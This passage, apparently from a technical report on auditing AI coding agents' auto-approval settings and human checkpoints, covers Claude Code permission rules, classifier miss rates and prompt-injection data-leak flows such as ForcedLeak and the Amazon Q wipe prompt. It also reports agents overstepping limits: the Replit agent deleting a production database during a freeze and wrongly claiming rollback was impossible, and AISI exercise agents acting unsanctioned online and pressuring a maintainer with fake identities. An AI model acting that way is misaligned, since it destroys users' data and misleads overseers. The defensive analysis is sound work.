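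Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The second stage accounts for much of that 17%. Without it, the classifier would miss only 6.6% of the real cases but would wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary calls, which would make it tiresome to use.

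In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the shared branch's history, a related action that the request doesn't authorise.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how well people do. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to a production database. Anthropic also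 commissioned the study to support a change it wanted to make. The gap is too large for these objections to explain entirely, though Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with much worse results. Claude Code ran in auto mode on 128 scenarios that varied in how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142). Some of those actions may have been project edits that never go to the classifier, but the miss rate was 70% among the 160 actions in the classifier's tier. Another Claude model judged which actions were excessive, with human verification. The test also used an older model, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an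 AI safety company. On Apollo's synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

These results probably differ so much because the tests contain different cases. The classifier seems good at spotting commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, but much worse at spotting commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. Published miss rates for auto mode run from under 6% to 81%, so a single error rate in a scan report would be misleading.

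Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is the result most favourable to auto mode, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the average success rate was only 0.09% in bypassPermissions mode, which runs without the classifier. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

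### Five commands under one set of rules

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose the allow list contains "git \*" and "npm test \*", the ask list contains "git push \*", and the deny list contains "rm \*". The outcome for five commands depends on the mode as well as the rules.

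| Command | Manual | Auto | dontAsk | bypassPermissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| git commit -m "Fix typo" | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| npm test | Runs | Runs, or goes to the classifier | Runs | Runs |
| git push origin main | Asks | Asks | Refuses | Asks |
| npm test && rm -r build | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| npm install express | Asks | Goes to the classifier | Refuses | Runs |

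The commit, which records a change on the user's own machine, matches only "git \*", so it runs. The push, which sends changes to a shared repository, matches both "git \*" and "git push \*". Claude Code checks the ask list first, so the user sees a prompt.

The rule "npm test \*" also matches npm test on its own, because a final space and asterisk cover the bare command. But auto mode sets aside allow rules that could let an agent run arbitrary code, including those for interpreters and for a package manager's run commands. Anthropic gives an exact rule for npm test as an example of one that stays in force, but doesn't make clear whether "npm test \*" does too.

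In the fourth command, && runs the second part only if the first succeeds. Claude Code checks the parts separately and refuses the whole line because one part matches the deny list, so the tests don't run either. If neither part had matched the deny or ask list, the line would have run without a prompt only if both parts were already approved.

No rule covers `npm install express`, which adds a package to the project, so what happens depends only on the mode. With the same settings file, Claude Code may ask, refuse, consult the classifier or run the command. If Claude Code's sandbox is turned on, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, even in Manual mode. The push would still trigger a prompt, because an ask rule for specific commands still applies in the sandbox.

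Claude Code matches its deny and ask rules against the text of a command, not its effect. Anthropic therefore warns that these rules are not a security boundary around a program, and recommends using a sandbox when a limit must be enforced.

### The same rules in other host applications

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sandbox_mode determines which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and approval_policy determines when it has to ask for approval, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Flowhat (2026), a personal blog, reports that by default Codex works in a sandbox with limited network access and asks before taking an action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. A scanner therefore has to read the two settings together, because the same approval policy permits more actions without asking when the sandbox is larger. Codex also has Auto-review and Full Access modes, which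 Trajectory Labs tested alongside Claude Code's auto mode and bypassPermissions, respectively.

Claw, another agent that runs shell commands, uses "allow", "ask" and "deny" much as Claude Code does, but resolves conflicts the opposite way. An example in Claw's documentation uses an asterisk to deny every command, then allows pwd, which prints the current folder, and asks before running git status. The specific rules override the asterisk, so pwd runs. Claude Code would block everything under the same three rules, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

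A scanner that applied Claude Code's order to Claw's file would report that the agent could not run any commands. A general-purpose scanner therefore needs separate evaluation rules for each host application, including Cline, which according to Flowhat approves whole categories of action. It also has to recognise applications that have no approval step.

### Computing the effective permission

An agent's effective permissions are what it may do without asking after the host application has combined all its settings files, modes and rules. Anthropic's documentation lists five places from which Claude Code reads settings: managed settings from an administrator, command-line options, a local file for one person in one project, a project file shared by everyone working on a repository, and a user file for all of one person's projects. For most settings, earlier places override later ones. Claude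 Code merges permission rules instead, so a deny rule in any of the five places overrides an allow rule in any other.

A scanner that reads one settings file at a time can raise false alarms and miss real risks. If a developer's local file allows every command that starts with curl, a program that transfers data over the network, the scanner would report it. But the rule has no effect if the administrator's managed settings deny curl. The same scanner might find nothing to report in a project file that contains only a few deny rules. But if the developer's user file sets bypassPermissions as the starting mode, every command those rules don't cover can run without a prompt, except the few that always cause one.

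A session has only one mode at a time, so the starting mode can't be combined across settings files. Claude Code also ignores bypassPermissions in a project or local file and starts in Manual mode instead, so a newly downloaded repository can't use the setting to turn off the prompts. A scanner that finds it in either file should report that somebody tried to turn off the prompts, not that they are off. The setting does take effect in the user file.

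Claude Code applies allow rules in a project file only after the user has accepted a trust dialog that lists them, whereas deny and ask rules apply at once. It records the acceptance in another file, .claude.json in the home directory. The scanner has to read that file too to determine which allow rules are active.

Some of what determines whether a tool call needs human approval isn't in a settings file. A user can choose a mode with a command-line option or change it during a session with Shift+Tab. An organisation may also have hooks, which are its own programs that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can approve or block it. A hook's approval can't override a deny or ask rule, but an installed extension, which Anthropic calls a mod, sometimes can. On a machine with no managed settings and no login from a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would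 refuse. A scanner that reads only the files can therefore work out what the agent may do if the session starts normally, but not which mode the user later switched to.

Administrators can simplify the calculation with two managed settings that make it depend much less on each developer's choices. One, allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in all other settings files, and the other disables bypassPermissions.

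### What developers have approved

The largest published collection of these rules comes from the security company UpGuard (2026), which gathered 18,470 Claude Code local settings files from public GitHub repositories and counted the permissions in them.

| Command approved without a prompt | What the program does | Share of files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| find | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| rm | Deletes files | 22.2% |
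| curl | Transfers data over a network | 21.3% |
| git push | Sends code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| python or python3 | Runs Python code | 14.5% |
| node | Runs JavaScript code | 14.4% |
| bash | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rule. UpGuard is particularly concerned about combinations of permissions. An agent that can fetch code from the internet, run it and push changes could spread a malicious program from one developer's projects to others, as the Shai-Hulud worm did in 2025 by compromising developers' machines. UpGuard didn't find this happening through Claude Code, and it assumes that an attacker would first have to get instructions past the model.

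The files are an unusual sample. Claude Code configures git to ignore the local settings files it creates, so they shouldn't normally reach GitHub. The ones UpGuard found belong to people who created the file by hand or published it for some other reason. The percentages may be too high if those people are less careful than most, or too low if they reviewed the file and decided it was fit to publish. Public repositories also contain many hobby projects, so the settings for a company's agents could look quite different.

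Some of UpGuard's figures also support only narrower conclusions than UpGuard draws. It describes the 4,101 files that approve rm as 4,101 users, but one developer can have many repositories. The figure for deny rules covers only local files. The sample did not include user files, where a developer would more sensibly block a command everywhere, or managed settings, where an administrator would do so.

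According to Anthropic's usage data, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with a rule, but either way, at least 48% of users with a rule had one that could run almost anything. By comparison, the Python, Node and bash rules together appeared in at most 31.5% of files in UpGuard's sample.

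The publicly posted files therefore don't seem to exaggerate this problem. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted people rather than files, probably included more interpreters, and collected its data five months later, when such rules were spreading by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also used these numbers to argue that users should switch to auto mode.

### One line, different versions

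A rule approving every find command, the most common entry in the table, now allows less than it did when UpGuard counted it. The find program can delete each file it finds or run another command on it, so in January 2026 UpGuard considered such a rule dangerous. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.113, released on 17 April 2026, stopped these rules from approving find commands that execute or delete. In Manual mode, those commands now trigger a prompt unless a rule approves the exact command.

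Claude Code runs ordinary find searches without a prompt because they are on its built-in list of read-only commands. The line that UpGuard found in 29% of files therefore adds almost nothing to what the agent can do on an up-to-date machine, but it can approve deleting files on a machine with an older version of Claude Code. A scanner that doesn't record the version will either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss a real problem in the second.

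Other rules have changed in the same way. Until version 2.1.214, a rule that allowed edits in a project's src folder also allowed them in any other src folder further down the tree, according to Classmethod (2026), whose developer blog follows Claude Code releases. Anthropic's release notes show that before version 2.1.74, a user's allow rule could override an administrator's ask rule. An organisation might have written its policy correctly and still not have had the approval prompts it expected.

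Changes can also be short-lived. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) describes a release that applied the deny rules for reading files to more kinds of shell command. A rule protecting folders named "build" then blocked npm run build, the usual command for building a project, and Anthropic reversed the change the next day. For about a day, developers with identical settings could have had different effective permissions depending on when they had last updated.

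Without any settings, the starting mode can depend on the version. On an Enterprise plan, a developer who has never chosen a mode starts an interactive session in Manual mode on older versions and in auto mode from version 2.1.283, if auto mode is available. Upgrading alone can therefore mean that a classifier reviews commands that previously caused a prompt.

### Credentials inside saved approvals

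Lakera, an AI security company, explains that when a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code may save the command's exact text, including any password or access token, in the local settings file. Developers who publish a package to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, can then upload that file with the rest of the project folder without noticing.

Lakera monitored about 46,500 npm packages as developers published or updated them. It found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 files in 30 packages contained credentials. These included npm publishing tokens, GitHub access tokens, and some plain-text user names and passwords. Fewer than one package in a thousand was affected, but about one in thirteen of the published settings files contained credentials. Lakera didn't examine files that never leave a developer's machine, where the proportion might be different.

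A scanner that sorts rules by breadth would put a rule that approves only one exact command last, even if the command contains a credential. It should therefore search the text of every rule for credentials as a separate check, and hide any it finds before writing the report. If the file has already been published, the owner has to replace the credential, because copies of the package remain available after the rule is deleted.

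### What an auto-approval finding must state

A finding should quote the rule exactly, with any credentials hidden, or name the mode if no rule is involved. A single space can change which commands a rule approves. Bash(ls \*) approves only the ls command, while Bash(ls\*) also approves lsof, a different program that lists open files.

The finding should give the file's path and scope, because a rule in a local file affects one person in one project, while the same rule in the project file affects everyone who works on the repository. If another file cancels the rule, the finding should name that file too, because a later change to it could bring the rule back into force without anybody noticing.

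The finding should include the host application's version and the version on which the scanner's rules are based. If those rules date from January, the scanner's result for `find` will be wrong on any machine running a version later than 2.1.112.

The finding should also describe, in plain words, the widest action that the rule permits. For "npm test \*", that is running any code that the agent can write into the tests, under the developer's account. For "git \*" with pushes on the ask list, it includes discarding work that the developer hasn't committed. A classifier may block some of these actions, so the finding should state whether one reviews the call or the rule lets the call skip that review.

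Finally, the finding should name who can change the setting. An administrator can change managed settings, the developer can change a user file, and anyone who can get a change merged into the repository can change a project file. In bypassPermissions mode, the finding should also name the agent, because Claude Code lets it write to the project's .claude folder without approval.

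## Missing human checkpoints

Even when a host application runs a tool call without asking for approval, a person may still be able to stop the action before it takes full effect. For example, a coding agent might push its work to a branch without asking anyone, but the repository might be set to block the merge until a colleague approves it. The merge, unlike the push, then has a human checkpoint, a step that holds a particular action until a person allows or refuses it.

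Auto-approval depends on the host application's settings, but a human checkpoint can be anywhere between the model's request and its effect, including in the tool server or the system behind it. A scanner therefore has to trace an action from request to effect before it can report that a checkpoint is missing.

Most agent actions don't need a human checkpoint. Consequential ones do, meaning those that are hard to reverse, affect people or systems outside the agent's own workspace, or access private information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four categories that ordinary users can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan didn't intend the list to be complete. Changing the settings of a live system fits none of these categories, and a shell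 command can fall under any of them.

### Controls that resemble a checkpoint

An allowlist sets in advance which servers or tools an agent may use. In AstrBot, an open-source host application, a user can switch each tool server on or off from a dashboard. If a mail server is on, the agent can send any message to anyone. The list can remove tools the agent doesn't need, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to review a message before the agent sends it.

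A log records an action, and people usually see a notification too late to refuse the action. Some notifications give the user time to cancel, as when an agent will send a message in thirty seconds unless the user stops it. This still isn't a checkpoint, because the agent sends the message if nobody is looking at the screen.

An undo function repairs damage after the agent has acted. It may be more useful than a checkpoint for an overwritten file, because it works even if nobody noticed the mistake in time, but it can't help with an email that a stranger has already read.

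Telling the agent to ask first doesn't create a checkpoint either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to, because nothing outside the model enforced her instruction.

A human checkpoint requires a person to decide, so approval by another model doesn't count. If a user accepts an agent's plan, that is a checkpoint on starting the work but not on each later action. A colleague's review of the merge also counts, even if they have never opened the host application.

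The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call. It states that there "SHOULD" always be "a human in the loop", but uses "must", the term for a binding requirement, for matters such as the metadata in each request. A host application that never asks anyone for approval can therefore still conform to MCP. Even a host that follows the recommendation might lack a checkpoint, because it could let users deny a call without making the call wait for their answer.

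### How many applications have an approval step

Majeed and colleagues measured how often developers build such a step into host applications. To find their 1,723 applications, they ran 46 searches on GitHub: 17 for phrases in a project's description or topics, and 29 for code that MCP clients typically contain. The searches returned 21,355 repositories. The researchers removed duplicates and projects with no update since January 2024, then dropped any with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) or less than 10 kilobytes of content, which left 6,994 candidates.

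Many of these repositories were tool servers, software libraries or plain documentation. Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 68 by hand and found only 21 host applications. They then used gpt-5, an OpenAI model, to sort the rest, based on each project's introduction and the files that mentioned MCP most. When tested on the 68 hand-sorted repositories, the model identified 19 of the 21 host applications and didn't mislabel any other repository as one. The researchers also checked 30 of the repositories it had labelled as host applications and found that 29 were labelled correctly.

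A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, then read up to 20 files from each application and classified three controls: whether the application logs tool activity by default, whether it checks a user-controlled list of servers or tools, and whether it holds a tool call until the user responds. The model could also mark a control as unsure, and the researchers settled most of those cases by hand. Across these controls and two other properties, its answers matched the researchers' 98.3% of the time on 50 applications and 96.5% on a random 30. The first figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same 50 applications to define the categories.

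| Control | Holds a call for a person? | Share of applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | No | 90.8% |
| Allowed list | No | 77.2% |
| Approval step | Yes | 37.2% |
| Neither allowed list nor approval step | No | 20.0% |

The most common design, used in 40.0% of applications, has a log and an allowlist but no approval step. Another 32.3% have all three controls. In the 20.0% with neither an allowlist nor an approval step, the model's request is enough to run any tool on any connected server. Some of these applications, 3.5% of the total, don't keep a log either.

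An application can have an approval step in its code that isn't switched on. Majeed and colleagues read the applications' code but didn't run them. One application they describe, 5ire, lets the user allow a tool always, never or only once. If the user chooses "always", that tool's later calls run without approval. Claude Code also has an approval step, but a quarter of its interactive sessions start in a mode that skips most approval prompts. The share of applications that ask for approval by default is therefore probably lower than 37.2%.

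However, gpt-5-mini counted an approval step only if the files clearly showed one, so it could have missed a step in a file it wasn't given. About 10% of the sample is infrastructure, such as proxies that pass calls along and may have no user to ask. Another 22% is tools for building and testing AI systems. The study also covers only open-source projects and gives a hobby project with ten stars the same weight as one with thousands of users.

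Counting tool calls instead of applications gives a very different result. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its public API, where a few popular applications can account for many calls. "In the loop" is also a looser test than a blocking step, since it could include someone who only watches.

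### Whether a prompt prevents harm

The argument that a checkpoint reduces harm assumes that the person who answers the prompt sees what the action will really do, understands it, has the time and attention to consider it, and refuses it when they should. If any of these assumptions fails, the prompt may only delay the harm.

Approval prompts often don't show users everything an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

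Clear wording alone doesn't stop people from approving actions they didn't ask for. In August 2026 Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones.

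Some of those approvals were reasonable. 88% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 participants also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. They had no real money or files at stake, so they may have been less cautious than they would be at home.

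People who answer many approval requests stop considering them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer of the plainly dangerous commands as a session went on. This is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, which doesn't prove it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found similar habits among 203 developers who use coding agents. In their survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%). Among developers who carefully review an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference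 small enough to be chance.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. All of these findings come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may overstate how careful they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that oversight of an agent often lapses without the user noticing, and users can't report those lapses in a survey.

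Real work is the hardest place to measure whether people refuse when they should. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own projects at stake. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

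Prompts therefore stop some harmful actions, but the share ranged from about one in seven in Anthropic's experiment to three in five in Yan's. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain part of the difference.

Prompts can also drive people to remove the checkpoint, so an organisation that requires approval for everything may end up with most actions running without it. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which attributes the habit of always allowing actions to excessive and uninformative prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

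### Saving prompts for actions that matter

The usual response is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox limits the damage from routine actions, and the host application prompts only for actions that are irreversible or reach outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats manual approval as a rarely used fallback to such limits. Cosmic, citing Anthropic's study, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. Asking about those alone would mean about one prompt for every 125 actions, and actions that reach outside the sandbox would add more.

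In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he switches back to approving each item himself.

It is less certain that people consider each prompt more carefully when they see fewer prompts. A second group in Yan's experiment saw 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model let eight routine actions through. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who saw every prompt. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

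That last figure leaves out actions that participants had already blocked with "never". Even with those included, the third group stopped only 39.6% of unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison isn't fully random. A day of 18 actions is also too short for much fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts might still help a developer who would otherwise see hundreds. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

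Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorize tools based on their names, descriptions and input schemas. In simulations of a rule that forbade one category of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. It also judges each tool as a whole, but whether a call is reversible depends on the circumstances. A user can recover a deleted file if version control has a copy, but perhaps not if the agent created it five minutes ago. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, which would require the host application to know about backups and saved versions.

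A shell makes the sorting even harder because one tool covers both harmless and irreversible actions. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma Security's advice that an agent able to run arbitrary code should need human approval for almost everything outside a narrow routine. For a coding agent, this could bring back the constant prompts unless the routine is broad. A sandbox can make a broad routine acceptable, but only if someone has configured it correctly.

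### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Nobody had attacked the system. The approval requirement was only an instruction to the agent, and there was no separate step to block the command until a person approved it.

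The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He recovered the data manually. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the strongest of these measures, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

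Anthropic describes similar cases from inside the company. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. Another tried to run database migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a more serious case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

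These agents were trying to complete the exercise, and no outsider had manipulated them. In some runs, the task description mistakenly implied that they couldn't complete it by permitted means. AISI had also deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so 10 in 122 isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

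AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but nothing had held the earlier actions for approval. The software project's own checkpoint stopped the malicious code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer could read the proposed code and had no interest in helping the agent finish its task, which put them in a better position than most people answering an approval prompt.

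### When nobody is there to ask

An agent that runs unattended on a schedule has nobody to answer its prompts. If an action needs approval, the host application can refuse it, stop the agent, wait, or run the action anyway. According to Anthropic, if the classifier in a Claude Code session blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the application prompts the user if one is present. If there is no user interface, it ends the process.

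Refusing an action or ending the process prevents the action, so a scan should record it as blocked and not report a missing checkpoint. Neither counts as a human checkpoint, though, because no person decides. Waiting for a person to decide keeps the checkpoint but delays the action. If forty requests have built up by morning, the reviewer has to judge them quickly and without having seen the work that led to them, which makes approval fatigue more likely.

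Running an action when its approval request times out is dangerous, because the action then goes ahead without review whenever no one is there to respond. A scanner that checks only whether the approval step exists would miss this.

A host application can also send requests to a reviewer who is elsewhere. Before auto mode was available, Kai built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to Slack for a person to review. This is a checkpoint if the action waits for the reply, though someone answering on a phone may have little information on which to base a decision.

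Many teams review the finished work instead. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has their code changes ready for review by morning. This review is a real checkpoint if nobody can merge the changes without it. But the agent may also have read files, run commands or contacted outside services, and the finished code may show no trace of this. A log could record these actions, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do. An overnight agent therefore needs limits strict enough to prevent it from doing anything consequential before the review.

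People can also be present without paying attention. Kai usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when needed. A scanner can detect that a session is interactive, but not whether the user is watching it. Testing what the application does when the user doesn't answer is more reliable.

### What a checkpoint finding must state

The finding should name the class of action, such as deleting or publishing, the tool that performs it, and the system affected. "Can delete" means little unless the reader knows whether the agent can delete its own temporary files or the customer database. Some tools can perform several classes of action, and a shell may be able to perform all of them.

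The reader also needs to know whether someone could reverse the action and what evidence supports that. A backup that someone has successfully restored is good evidence, but the agent's own assurance is not, as Lemkin discovered. For outward-facing actions, the finding should distinguish deleting the record from undoing its effect, because people may already have read a public post by the time a user deletes it.

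Most importantly, the finding should state whether a step holds the action by default. It should also state where that step is and which settings or people can switch it off. If the scanner found an approval function in the code but couldn't determine whether it is active, the finding should say so. The finding should also include any checkpoint outside the host application, such as a merge rule, because a reader who doesn't know about it might add an unnecessary second prompt.

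The scanner should record what the person sees when asked for a decision, ideally by quoting the prompt. A raw command gives them less information than a preview of the changes. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of changed code are less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because the comparison gives them something concrete to check.

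Finally, the finding should state whether the application refuses the action, stops, waits or goes ahead when nobody is present, and after how long. The documentation may not cover this, but a tester can find out by triggering a harmless request on a copy of the agent and leaving the request unanswered.

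## Which combinations of settings are most dangerous

An agent can leak data without a shell, a bug or a malicious tool. Suppose an AI sales assistant can read web pages, look up customer records and send email, and its host application auto-approves all three tools. If a web page contains planted instructions and the agent follows them, it can look up the customer list and email it to a stranger. A scanner that rates each tool separately would find little to report, because these are ordinary office tasks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that each operation in such a leak appears legitimate and that only the pattern of data flow reveals it.

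The tools in a dangerous combination can come from different servers. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server and a banking server connected to one assistant. The weather server can't query the bank, but text it returns can lead the assistant to do so, and users have no immediate way to set a boundary between the two. Someone who reviews the weather server alone can't tell what it will be able to reach.

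Figures in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) show how much a server-by-server review would miss. The researchers collected 1,360 tool servers with 12,230 tools and looked for tools that bring in outside content, read private data or send data over a network. They used a language model to pick out likely candidates, then ran those tools, using fake private data where they could. They confirmed at least one such tool on 370 servers, but only two had all three kinds. A reviewer looking for a complete leak path inside a single server would therefore flag those two and pass the other 368.

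Connecting an agent to three separate servers still creates a path for leaking data if one brings in outside content, one reads private data and one sends data out. The sample had 128 servers of the first kind, 155 of the second and 96 of the third. Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains of tools and completed a leak in nine of them. They succeeded with five of the seven models, so the choice of model also affects the risk.

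### Toxic flows, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A toxic flow is a chain of tools that are each legitimate but together let injected instructions leak data or cause damage. The term comes from Invariant Labs, now the research division of the security company Snyk. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which documents the scanner mcp-scan (a different program from mcp-scanner), defines two kinds of toxic flow.

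A data leak flow needs three components: an untrusted content tool, which returns text that an outsider could have written; a private data tool, which gives the agent access to private data; and a public sink, which lets the agent send information to the outsider. A destructive flow needs only an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool, which can do something irreversible and damaging, such as deleting a file or sending money.

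One tool can fill several of these roles, and a shell can fill all of them. Whether content is untrusted depends on who can write it, not on who owns the system that stores it. Help Net Security describes a case called ForcedLeak, in which planted instructions entered a company's own Salesforce customer database through a public web form, and the agent treated the record containing them as authoritative. A scanner that labels every internal database as trusted would miss this flow.

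The components of a data leak flow match what Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had called the "lethal trifecta" six weeks earlier. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products affected by this kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's official tool server. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. Willison worries about users who combine tools themselves. He advises them to avoid the trifecta entirely, because no vendor is responsible for the combination and nobody else will close the channel for them.

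Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs at least some supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working in a test environment with no sensitive data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

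The properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web and then makes a one-way switch to internal systems. The switch removes its ability to communicate, so it can't send anything out even if planted text is still in the model's context. Starting a new session gives similar protection only if nothing carries over. An agent that saves notes in one session and reads them in another can bring planted instructions into a session with different tools, so a scanner should treat such notes as untrusted content.

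Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, whereas the Rule of Two and toxic flows also cover sabotage. The difference matters for attacks like the one on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, in July 2025. An attacker used a GitHub pull request to put a prompt into its extension for the editor VS Code, telling the agent to wipe local files and delete cloud resources. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026), an article on research by the company Noma Security, argues that the Rule of Two failed here, because the agent met only two of the conditions and sent nothing out.

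That criticism seems to misread property C, which includes changing state. Deleting files changes state, and a company's cloud account is a sensitive system, so the agent had all three properties once the attacker's text reached it. The article's other example, the Replit agent that deleted a live database, is a better criticism because it involved no attacker. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that changes production systems with little human intervention, which the rule permits if the agent reads only trustworthy material. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes. A scanner should therefore report a destructive tool with no checkpoint even if the agent reads nothing from outside.

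### Counting the paths in one agent

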